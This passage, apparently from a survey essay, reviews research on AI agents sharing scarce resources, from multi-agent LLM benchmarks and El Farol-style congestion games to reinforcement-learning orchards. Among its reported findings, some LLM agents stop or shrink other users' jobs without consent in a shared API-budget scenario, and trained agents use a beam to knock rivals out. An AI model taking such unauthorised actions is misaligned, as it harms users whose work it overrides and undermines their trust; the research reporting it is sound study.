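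The number of AI agents using a resource can grow much faster than the number of animals on a pasture, where a new herd takes years to breed. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. In nearly all the models of the previous section, more users mean more overuse, so a plentiful resource may become crowded within months.

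Agents' speed makes them harder to supervise, but it can also help them keep agreements. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to supervise them in real time. It gives the example of the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse commonly attributed to automated trading. Fast agents can also catch cheating sooner, but only if they watch one another. The agreement among ten fishing crews needed a discount factor of 0.75 per round, where a round is the time the others take to notice cheating and respond. If they responded ten times a season instead of once, the agreement would hold even if they valued next season's profits at only about 6 per cent of this season's.

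Designers can rewrite both the agents' goals and the rules they work under, which is the agents' biggest advantage over human users. A company can make all its agents count one another's losses, which is not possible with a village of herders. It can also build a market. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for their users. The assistant that gives way receives virtual currency from the other and can spend it on a request its own user cares about more.

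This power is much weaker when the agents have different owners. A company that programs its agents to limit their use of a public service mostly leaves more for its competitors' agents, so the companies face the same choice as the herders. Rewriting the agents then solves the problem only if the owners can agree.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

*Worse Together* tests what happens when people's agents share a resource. Paliskara and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, built four simulated environments with 77 scenarios. In each scenario, they compared a coordinator (a single agent serving all the users) with a team in which every user had their own agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. They normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. They used up to five models in each environment: Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic,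 GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-max from Alibaba.

The coordinator did better in all four environments. The table gives results for the two Claude models in three of them, with teams that could exchange messages. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible. The third shows the share of urgent patients for whom the clinic both found an appointment in time and rebooked the patient they displaced.

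| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth environment, agents arranged a group meal or trip. One user made a specific request, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

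#### The shared budget

The budget environment is the closest to Hardin's pasture. Between 4 and 16 researchers have overnight jobs on one API key, and the budget cannot cover them all. In one scenario, four researchers need a total of 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs 72 million for tests that will decide a product launch, Viktor needs 54 million for a scientific paper, Omar needs 72 million for routine checks, and Rosa needs 90 million for her project.

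The jobs start automatically. If nobody intervenes, they use about 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours. The work takes fifteen hours, so nothing finishes. This probably explains much of why teams without messages reached only 7 per cent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

The scenario is a genuine commons in that one user's restraint cannot save the other users' jobs, and an agent acting alone can save its own user's work only by harming theirs. If Rosa withdraws, the remaining jobs still need 198 million tokens, and the budget still runs out before any of them finishes. An agent can rescue its user's work by speeding up its own jobs or by cancelling other users' jobs, which the system lets anyone do.

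But the users' wishes were easier to reconcile than those of Hardin's herders. Omar had told his agent to drop as many checks as necessary, and Rosa had said that Friday was fine. With those concessions, Nadia's tests and half of Viktor's runs would have fit, at 99 million tokens. So the agents could have avoided much of the loss by sharing and acting on what their users had said.

Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6-sol. This resembles Aristotle's overstaffed household more than herders racing to add cattle. Teams of different sizes were given different scenarios, so team size may not account for the whole drop.

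The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. That makes sense if no job can finish until someone cuts total demand, but users whose jobs were stopped would probably not consider it cooperation. A Claude model judged whether the other agent had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

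Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped at every team size, whether the leader alone could change jobs or could only advise. This is weaker evidence of spontaneous cooperation than it may seem, because the users had told their agents to follow the leader's decisions and so had in effect made the binding agreement that a commons lacks.

With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, the leader's team even beat the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8. But that comparison favours the leader, because the leader was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

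#### The merge queue

In the merge queue, four agents each try to get a correction into a program before its release. Every correction must pass tests on one or two shared machines. In one scenario, the corrections need 130 minutes of testing and only 105 are available, so the best plan leaves one out. Testing time is rival, so an agent that gets its own correction in first may push out a more important one, which makes this a mild commons problem.

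Of any two corrections they merged, the teams put the more valuable one first only 19 to 49 per cent of the time, while the coordinator did so 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Giving the agents more information mostly fixed this. When the researchers told every agent the release manager's order of priority and had a leader announce that the last correction would miss the release, teams with either Claude model reached 97 per cent of the best possible value. Opus 5 did about as well with the order but no leader. Agents determined to get their own work in first would probably have ignored the order.

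#### The clinic

The clinic's appointments are also rival, since its calendar is full and an urgent patient can get in only if a routine one moves. But unlike Hardin's herders, the agents failed by taking too little. Sonnet 5 offered most of the patients it failed to book in time an alternative, such as a waiting list or self-care advice. Opus 5 often booked a later day. The failure combines miscoordination with a poor rule of thumb about when to move an appointment.

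Teams did worse when information was scattered, as Hogg's argument would suggest. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol's team succeeded in 57 per cent of cases and its coordinator in 93 per cent. When the facts arrived in one call, the team succeeded in 93 per cent and the coordinator in 97 per cent. More communication did not always help, however. Opus 5's teams did better without direct messages (81 per cent) than with them (70 per cent), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

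Instructions worked much better. The researchers told the agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from relatives and other callers, and to book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose to 95 per cent and Sonnet 5's to 92 per cent, higher than the rates of their coordinators, which did not have these instructions.

#### The group order

When agents arrange a meal or a trip for 4, 8 or 16 people, the users share a spending cap or a fixed price. One user might make a special request, such as ordering only a side dish or paying more than an even share. Some of the conflict is over a common-pool resource, because money spent on one person's dinner is not available for another's. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the special request, such as removing an item the user had asked for.

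The largest identifiable problem was that agents checked out before reading their messages. The request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 per cent of completed team orders, but it was in that agent's context in only 47 to 67 per cent. The researchers reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read everything. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73 per cent of reruns, compared with 46 per cent when the order was rerun without the block. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent. Putting a leader in charge of checkout made almost no difference. A quota would not have helped either, because the agent had not read the request.

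#### What the comparison can separate

Unlike a team, the coordinator serves everyone and has access to everyone's requests. Its advantage therefore doesn't distinguish the harm caused by separate goals from the harm caused by missing information.

*CooperBench* (2026) found that agents working together on a coding task did much worse than one agent with the same total workload, which suggests that agents can lose a great deal even when their goals agree. Worse results from several agents than from one are therefore not enough to diagnose a tragedy of the commons. A better test is to give every agent full and timely information and see whether overuse continues. The merge queue results suggest that overuse would mostly stop in that case. It is still unclear whether it would stop for the API budget, because the leaders that improved the results supplied both information and authority.

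The researchers are releasing 74 of the scenarios, all but those for the merge queue, as a benchmark called MAMUBench, which others could use to run such a test. It would be expensive, because running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents that can exchange messages takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

Giving everyone the same agent does not fully solve the problem. The coordinators left 36 per cent of the API budget's possible value unrealised with Opus 5 and 68 per cent with Sonnet 5. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have designed most LLM agents to satisfy one dominant user, whose instructions are the only source of authority. An agent that serves several people has to decide whose instructions count when they conflict, and competing companies may not trust any single agent to make that decision.

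## Capacity that overloads instead of running out

If competing owners cannot agree on a single agent, each will keep its own, and those agents often decide only whether to use a shared system now or wait. Suppose the depot from the first section has a socket for each of its twenty vans, but the power trips if more than four charge in the same hour, and then no van gets any charge. Unlike the fish in an overfished lake, the power is fully restored the next hour.

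In general, N agents share a system with capacity C. If no more than C agents try to use it in a round, all who try succeed. If more try, the system overloads and fails for that round. The capacity-to-population ratio, C/N, is the share of the agents that the system can serve at once. At the depot, it is 4/20, or 0.2.

Hardin's herders would be better off if they all kept fewer cattle. No single choice works for all twenty vans, since the power trips if they all charge and goes unused if they all wait. In the best outcome, four charge and sixteen wait, but agents that reason the same way from the same information cannot tell which of them should be among the four.

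### The El Farol bar problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this difficulty into a well-known puzzle in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). He imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to a bar inspired by El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They cannot consult one another and know only how many people came in past weeks.

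If all 100 people forecast attendance in the same way, their response makes the forecast wrong. A forecast of 40 brings everyone to the bar, and a forecast of 80 brings nobody. A cleverer method also fails if everyone uses it. A shared rule can work only if it makes people act differently, for example by having each person go with a probability of a little under 60 per cent.

Arthur gave each simulated person a random handful of simple forecasts, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and each person acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance always settled at 60, although people kept switching forecasts. Regular cycles soon disappeared, because anyone who expected a crowd every third week stayed home that week.

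Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same set of forecasts. They would all find the same forecast most accurate, so either everyone would go or no one would. If all 100 people went in 60 weeks out of 100 and nobody went in the other 40, average attendance would be 60, but the bar would be too crowded to enjoy whenever anyone went.

### Why the spread of demand matters

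Challet and Zhang simplified the bar problem into the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win a point. Players remember only which side won in the last few rounds. Each player has several fixed strategies, each giving a side to choose for every possible recent history, and uses the one that would have scored best so far.

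With 1,001 players, a split of 500 to 501 earns the group 500 points, while a split of 1 to 1,000 earns it one. On average, about half the players choose each side whether the group does well or badly, so the size of the swings from round to round is a better measure of performance than the average. Challet and Zhang found smaller swings when players remembered more rounds. But when they kept replacing the worst player with an exact copy of the best, the population filled with clones and produced "tremendous waste".

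*Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* (Savit, Manuca and Riolo) compares players of the same game with players who choose by tossing a coin. In a group of 101, players with short memories did much worse than coin-tossers. Players who remembered six rounds did better than coin-tossers, but with still longer memories the results moved back towards those of coin-tossing.

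Players with short memories do badly because they have few distinct strategies to draw from, so many of them end up with similar ones. Suppose each player has two strategies, and side A wins after a certain run of results. Every strategy that prescribed A after that run gains a point. The next time the run occurs, only players whose strategies both prescribe B choose B. They make up about a quarter of the players, and the other three quarters choose A and lose.

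Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for the effect of such herding. If N agents each try with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If the twenty vans choose independently with p = 0.2, the variance is 3.2, so demand typically differs from its average of four vans by about 1.8. A correlation of only 0.3 between the vans' choices multiplies the variance by 6.7 and raises the typical difference to 4.6 vans.

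Mori and Johnson's conclusion that correlation directly increases the risk of congestion is true of the severity of overloads, but not always of their frequency. Twenty independent vans would overload the depot in 37 per cent of hours. Perfectly correlated vans would overload it in only 20 per cent, but all twenty would then charge at once, and the power would go unused in the other 80 per cent of hours.

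### Johnson's experiment with seven agents

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), Neil Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, tested how more elaborate agents handle this kind of system. He was thinking of small devices that cannot rely on a central coordinator, such as monitors and infusion pumps that share one wireless channel in a hospital ward.

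His seven agents ran on six small, older language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with one GPT-2 model used twice. In each round, a model read the recent numbers of attempts, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicted the next number. Outside code, which knew the capacity, turned this prediction into a probability f that demand would stay within C. The agent then tried with probability

pf + (1 − p)(1 − f),

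where p is the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. If f is 0.3, the first tries with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7.

When demand stayed within capacity, agents that tried scored +1 and agents that held back scored −1. In an overload the scores were reversed, so holding back counted as a win.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

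| Level | Agents | Do they learn? | Do they form groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical, each trying with probability C/N | No | No |
| 2 | Identical models | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different models | No | No |
| 4 | Different models | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different models | Yes | Yes |

Learning changed an agent's disposition in response to its results. Johnson analyzed the first two levels mathematically and simulated the other three for capacities from 1 to 6, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity.

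When the resource was scarce, level 1 overloaded it least and level 2 most. Levels 4 and 5 did best once the capacity reached 4, with almost no overload at the highest capacities. The curves for all five levels crossed near C/N = 0.5. Johnson therefore concluded that sophistication usually hurts below this ratio and helps above it.

At level 5 the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one lone agent. If the members of each group act together, the variance of demand depends on the sum of the squares of the group sizes. Groups of 3, 3 and 1 give 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 49 for a single group of seven. Grouping therefore reduced overload when capacity was scarce, but increased it slightly when capacity was plentiful. In runs with 15 agents, it lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

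### What the crossover depends on

Level 1 is simple enough to work out by hand. With a capacity of 1, each agent tries with probability 1/7. The chance that nobody tries is (6/7)⁷, or 34 per cent, and the chance that exactly one does is 7 × (1/7) × (6/7)⁶, or 40 per cent. The system overloads in the remaining 26 per cent of rounds. With a capacity of 5, each agent tries with probability 5/7, and the chance that six or seven try and overload the system is 7 × (5/7)⁶ × (2/7) + (5/7)⁷, or 36 per cent.

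Johnson built the right probability into these agents, which gives them an advantage unrelated to simplicity. The agents at levels 4 and 5 started with dispositions spread evenly from 0 to 1. If their models make the same forecast, a follower tries with probability f and its opposite tries with probability 1 − f, so the average is one half whatever f is. Expected demand is then 3.5, whatever the capacity. Learning changes the dispositions, but Johnson reports that average demand at level 5 stayed around 3 or 4 even when there was room for more.

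It is therefore worth comparing level 1 with seven agents that ignore capacity altogether and toss fair coins.

| Capacity | C/N | Overload if each agent tries with probability C/N | Overload if each agent tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coins reproduce the main pattern. They do far worse than level 1 when capacity is scarce and far better when it is plentiful, and the two curves cross at exactly C/N = 0.5, where the two kinds of coin are the same. Johnson attributes the crossover to the groups starting to fit within the capacity. Grouping did change the overload rates, but agents with no models, learning or groups would also produce a crossover near 0.5, so the crossover is weak evidence for his explanation.

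Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run identical, cheap software in all of the cars. This would work only if someone gave the software the right ratio of stations to cars, or a way to find it. But Johnson assumes that such agents know neither the capacity nor how many other agents there are.

"Intelligence" in the title is also misleading. The models have between 124 million and 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the higher levels add variety, learning and grouping rather than more capable models. Johnson argues that devices without a reliable connection would run models of this size, which is a reasonable defence of the choice but does not make the experiment a test of intelligence. He also added the grouping through separate code that let agents join others with similar dispositions, and he leaves open whether real devices would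 form groups without it.

The overload rate ignores unused capacity, so agents that never tried would get a perfect score. With a capacity of 6, the level-1 agents overload in 34 per cent of rounds and the fair coins in 1 per cent. But if nobody gets through in an overload, slightly more level-1 agents than fair coins get through per round on average, 3.6 against 3.4. If each agent tried with a probability of about 0.72, an average of 4.3 would get through per round, more than in either case, with an overload rate of 10 per cent.

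#### Winning by staying away

When the system's capacity was 1, the level-5 agents overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet the followers among them won 84.2 per cent of the time. Johnson describes this as some individuals profiting while the group fails.

The payoff rule explains most of this result. When demand is nearly always too high, the models forecast another overload, so the followers hold back and score a point. The agents that do the opposite keep trying and cause the overload. An agent that uses the resource wins only if there is no overload, which was the case in only 8.5 per cent of rounds, so at least nine tenths of the followers' wins must have come from holding back. Holding back saves a device the battery power that a failed attempt would use, but a van that wins this way still hasn't charged its empty battery.

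### Larger commercial models

Johnson cites his work with Dhwanil Mori as evidence that the failures are not limited to small models. Mori and Johnson used the same payoff rule with groups of three or four agents. They told each agent the capacity and the number of players, showed it recent attendance, and asked for a decision with a brief reason. They tested three larger models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and three smaller ones (GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku).

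With four agents and a capacity of 2, the larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. Agents choosing by independent coin flips would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent. The agents knew the capacity, so the result avoids one weakness of the seven-agent experiment.

But the coin flips are meant to match demand to capacity, whereas Mori and Johnson told the agents to maximise their own payoffs. An agent that tries wins if at most one of the other three does, and an agent that holds back wins only if all three others try. If all four try with the same probability, they are in a Nash equilibrium when trying and holding back are equally likely to win, which happens at a probability of about 0.65. The system then overloads in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models' result is close to that, so it may reflect the payoff rule more than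 poor reasoning. The larger models did considerably worse than self-interest alone would explain.

It is less clear that their size was the reason. Mori and Johnson also varied the agents' personalities and the amount of added randomness across the 43 runs, and they acknowledge that these differences may have affected the comparison. They give no margins of error for it.

Personality mattered. In runs with three agents on larger models and a capacity of 1, the overload rate was 89 per cent when all were optimists, 81 per cent when all followed trends, 70 per cent when all were contrarians and 25 per cent when all were cautious. The optimists were told to expect an uncrowded bar, which is close to being told to go. A few more optimists in the larger models' runs could have produced much of the gap.

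Mori and Johnson think the agents failed because they reasoned alike and so moved together, but their own measure of independence gives this explanation little support. The four single-personality groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98 on a scale where 3 means that three agents' choices were uncorrelated. Mori and Johnson warn that the measure is uninformative when agents try in nearly every round, as the optimists did. But such agents overload the system because their average demand is too high, whether or not they move together.

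Across all the runs, nearly half of the 154 agents belonged to a type that tried in about 85 per cent of rounds and rarely got through. Another quarter tried in only 20 per cent of rounds, and their longest wait without success averaged 73.5 rounds. No group settled into a steady rate of attempts near C/N. Communication may help somewhat. According to Mori and Johnson, the 20 agents that could talk to one another in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) kept attendance only slightly above the threshold.

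### Copies that need to differ

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested herding more directly. They gave 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, and rewarded each model for giving a different answer from a second copy of itself. The copies still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time on average, compared with 3.5 per cent for pairs of people. When the reward was for matching, the models matched 72 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent.

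The models often recognized in their written reasoning that they needed an obscure answer, but a copy that reasons the same way may well think of the same one. Pairing different models reduced the matches, as did raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, but neither change made the models do as well as people. Telling a model that it faced a copy of itself made little difference on average.

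Newer models may be better at this. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play one-round games without communication. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for a Nash equilibrium. In two-player games that rewarded different choices, several of Google's open Gemma models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash did well. Size did not predict success among the open models, which counts against a general rule that larger models coordinate worse.

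But two players are much easier to coordinate than a depot full of vans. Sinishaw and colleagues also ran congestion games with four to six agents, leaving out GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash because of the cost. With two options, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5, and most of the others scored below zero. With three options, even those two scored slightly below zero.

Letting agents watch one another can make herding worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play the bar problem with room for seven. They varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see. The group tended to do worse as its members saw more, though not with every increase. The agents avoided what they had seen others do, and when many agents react this way to the same past,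 they change course together, as Arthur's bar-goers would if they shared a forecast.

That finding comes from one small model in one congestion game, and the wording mattered here too. Ilami and Heydari had to describe going to the bar as the attractive default because the agents otherwise tended to stay at home. Still, the finding helps explain why the order of priority helped so much in the merge queue. Each agent could use the order to determine when to go ahead and when to wait, whereas a list of past attendance gives every agent the same hint.

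## Agents that learn by trial and error

Agents that harvest a living resource have to learn where to go, how fast to harvest and how to respond to rivals, whereas the agents in the previous section only had to decide whether to try or wait. Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error, making them more likely to repeat actions that lead to reward. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, used it to train twelve agents in a simple video game with a shared orchard.

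### The Commons Game

The agents move around a grid and collect apples, their only source of reward. The map resets after each episode of 1,000 steps. Perolat and colleagues made regrowth depend on how many apples remain within two squares of an empty place. With one or two, the chance of a new apple is 1 per cent per step, so regrowth takes 100 steps on average. With three or four it takes 20 steps, and with more than four it takes 10. If the agents strip a patch, it stays bare until the episode ends. The orchard therefore resembles the logistic lake, except that each patch can die out separately.

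An agent can also fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit does not directly change either agent's score, but the shooter spends time aiming that it could have spent collecting apples, and the target cannot collect any while it is out.

Each agent learned separately, from its own rewards. A small neural network estimated how much future reward each of eight possible actions would bring, given the part of the map the agent could see. The agents acted at random at first, then increasingly chose the action with the highest estimate, though they still acted at random a tenth of the time. Their discount factor was 0.99 per step, so an apple 100 steps away counted for about 37 per cent as much as an apple now.

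Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone on a small map. The agent's harvest rose steadily, and it came close to the best possible policy, which leaves enough apples for more to grow. The learning method can therefore produce restraint when there are no rivals.

To describe a whole group, the researchers used four measures.

| Measure | Definition | Values with twelve agents |
|---|---|---|
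| Efficiency | Apples that all the agents together collect per step | Higher means a larger harvest |
| Equality | One minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality | 1 if all collect the same; 1/12 if one agent takes everything |
| Sustainability | The average step at which agents collect apples | About 500 if the harvest is steady; lower if it comes early |
| Peace | The average number of agents in play per step | 12 if the beam never hits anyone |

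A peace score of 9, for example, would mean that three agents were out of play at any moment, which takes about 120 hits in a 1,000-step episode.

### Three phases of training

For about the first 900 episodes, the group's total harvest was close to its peak because the agents were unskilled. They wandered about and took whatever apples they came across, which left plenty to regrow. They soon stopped firing the beam because it brought them no benefit they could detect.

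By about episode 900, the agents had learned to head for the densest patches and pick as fast as they could, which gave the apples no time to recover. At the worst point of this phase, the map was bare about 500 steps into the episode, and the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when they acted at random.

The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500. When apples were scarce, the agents learned that removing a rival left more for themselves, and they gradually began to fire when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

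The recovery happened because the beam kept enough agents out of play for the rest to harvest without restraint and still not strip the map. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the group's final sustainability was considerably lower.

Perolat and colleagues suggested that trial and error alone, without bargaining or appeals to officials, may sometimes be enough to manage a commons. That reading seems generous, because after thousands of episodes the agents harvested only slightly more than they had by moving at random, and they kept the apples alive by force. The recovery may also depend on the details of the game. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained ten selfish agents in a similar orchard. Their average harvest peaked near 67 apples early in training, then fell to about 50 as they learned to deplete the orchard, and it did not recover.

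### Why learning can lower everyone's reward

Suppose one apple is left in a patch, with ten empty places close enough to regrow from it. Each place has a 1 per cent chance of a new apple per step, so one should appear within about ten steps. An agent alone on the map would gain by waiting. With eleven rivals nearby, one of them will probably take the apple and the patch will die anyway, so the agent does better to take it first, just as each herder does better to add an animal.

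Agents quickly learn by trial and error to take apples rather than leave them, because the reward for taking an apple comes at once, while the benefit of leaving it comes later and often goes to another agent. All the agents learn this at about the same time. Each gains from becoming faster, given how the others currently behave, but its extra speed leaves fewer apples for everyone. The agents can therefore become more skilled while their rewards fall. They are still learning what their rewards encourage, but an engineer who watched only the rewards might think that training had broken down.

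### Territories and the incentive to fire

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. That agent settled in a small part of the map, kept the others out and harvested there without exhausting the apples. The other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map, and the agent with the beam collected more than they did. Like the owners of the fenced ranch in Hardin's encyclopedia entry, it stood to benefit from whatever it left to grow.

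Perolat and colleagues point out that some real fisheries are divided into territories, and that people in a similar laboratory game also divided up the resource. The eleven agents, however, stayed out because only one agent had the beam, not because they had agreed to a division.

Perolat and colleagues then armed all the agents and compared maps with different walls. Rewards were much less equal when each region had a single entrance, because one agent could guard it. With several entrances or no walls, the first agent to do well gained no lasting advantage. Its lead eventually faded on the basic single-entrance map too. But where one region had denser apples, which grew back faster, the other agents never caught up.

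To analyse the incentive to fire, the researchers ran simulations with different mixes of agents that fired the beam and agents that did not. They plotted the average reward of each kind in a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Late in training, agents that fired earned more than those that did not, whatever the mix. Firing was therefore the dominant choice, and the only Nash equilibrium was for everyone to fire. But the group's average reward was highest when seven agents did not fire.

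A few shooters probably help the group by reducing the number of harvesters, but additional shooters waste time and keep too many agents out of play. Firing the beam therefore creates a second commons problem, similar to herders adding cattle to a shared pasture.

That diagram does not include restraint as a choice. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew similar diagrams for restrained and selfish harvesters in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine games for studying such conflicts. Selfish harvesters earned more reward if some of the others were selfish, but restrained harvesters earned more if all the others were restrained. This is the assurance game that Runge saw in many villages. Even so, agents that learned only from their own rewards overused the resource.

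### Changing the rewards

Since selfish learners rarely reach the better outcome, much of the later research changes what they learn from. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of inequality. If agent i has recently earned rᵢ and each of the other N − 1 agents has earned some rⱼ, it learns from

rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

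The α term works like envy and lowers an agent's reward when it is behind, while the β term works like guilt and lowers the reward when the agent is ahead. With α at 5, the value that worked best, an agent with 10 apples whose four rivals have 14 each has an adjusted reward of 10 − 20 = −10.

In this version, which researchers call Harvest, the beam fined its target 50 points and took 1 point from the shooter. A single envious agent among five was enough to keep the harvest sustainable. It fined the others when they took too much, so the penalty came much sooner than the damage to the orchard. Guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it. But each hit removed as much reward as 51 apples provided, and Hughes and colleagues describe the losses as huge.

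Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave agents both a preference for equality and a direct concern for other agents' rewards. The agents considered expected future rewards instead of past ones. In Harvest and a river-cleaning game, they collected more in total than inequity-averse agents and shared it more equally.

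A simpler method is to make agents share their rewards. In one of the SocialJax experiments, each agent kept part of every reward and divided the rest equally among the others. The table's columns show how much an apple someone else picks is worth to an agent, compared with one it picks itself. On the closed map, the apples are in two rooms with one entrance each. On the partnership map, each room has two entrances, so it takes two agents to guard it.

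| Harvest map | 0 (selfish) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 (fully shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |

Full sharing raised the return sixfold on the open map, where a little sharing had almost no effect. A little sharing helped much more on the maps with rooms, probably because restraint is easier when fewer agents can reach the same apples.

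More altruism did not always improve returns. Guo and colleagues also trained agents to favour the others' rewards over their own, and these agents reached a return of only about 255 on the open map. They sometimes left apples for one another, and nobody picked them. This is an example of the underuse that Dutta and Sundaram had found in theory.

Wu's agents learned from their reputations. An agent lowered its rating of another for taking one of the last two apples in view, and raised it for standing next to one without taking it. Agents could also share their ratings. Each agent's overall reputation, between −1 and 1, was added to its reward at every step. The average harvest rose above 110 apples, more than twice what the selfish agents collected. It was highest when ratings reached every agent, but rewards were then less equal, perhaps because agents with bad reputations were penalized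 repeatedly.

This is good evidence that agents can learn to follow a norm, but weak evidence that they would develop one, because Wu wrote the rules for judging behaviour and heavily rewarded a good reputation. A perfect reputation was worth as much as picking an apple at every step, far more than any group earned from apples.

Agents can also reward or penalise one another. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an agent that is doing at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours its reward. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and that figure, and the agents adjust their rewards accordingly.

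For the two herders in the first section, this would swap the unequal payoffs. A herder who added an animal while the other held back would lose $75 instead of gaining $25, and the other would gain $25. Holding back would then be the dominant choice. In a Harvest game with twelve agents, an older method with fixed payments sustained the apples slightly better than the new one under ordinary conditions. But when Altmann and colleagues changed the size of the rewards during training, the older method deteriorated under three of the four patterns of change, while the new one held up much better. The new method depends on honest reports, since an agent that lies about the difference can impose undeserved penalties on others.

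A designer can also train agents directly for one of the four measures. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, ranked whole episodes by sustainability, equality or peace. A neural network learned from these rankings which actions to reward, using only what individual agents could see. The researchers steered the agents towards different goals by changing the ranking, without writing a reward for each action. They tested the method only in Harvest and call it a proof of concept.

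### Meeting unfamiliar agents

All these methods work best when one designer trains every agent. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a maker of self-driving cars, who does not know how many other companies' cars will be on the road. Melting Pot therefore tests trained agents alongside agents they did not encounter in training. Its first version had 21 games, including the three Harvest maps, and more than 80 tests.

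Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own rewards and others on the group's average reward. Across the suite, those trained on the average usually did worse with strangers. They had met only cooperators during training, so selfish agents could exploit them. Exceptions included a game about cleaning a river, in which only the agents trained on the average did significantly better than agents acting at random. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) includes a harder test on the partnership map, in which one trained agent joins six strangers that fire the beam unusually often.

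How much damage one selfish agent can do depends on the map. In SocialJax, one selfish agent severely reduced the others' returns on the open map because it took the last apple in patch after patch. On the closed map, that much damage required more than one selfish agent, because an agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other. Language models face the same difficulty. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), one restrained model could not save an orchard when four others stripped it.

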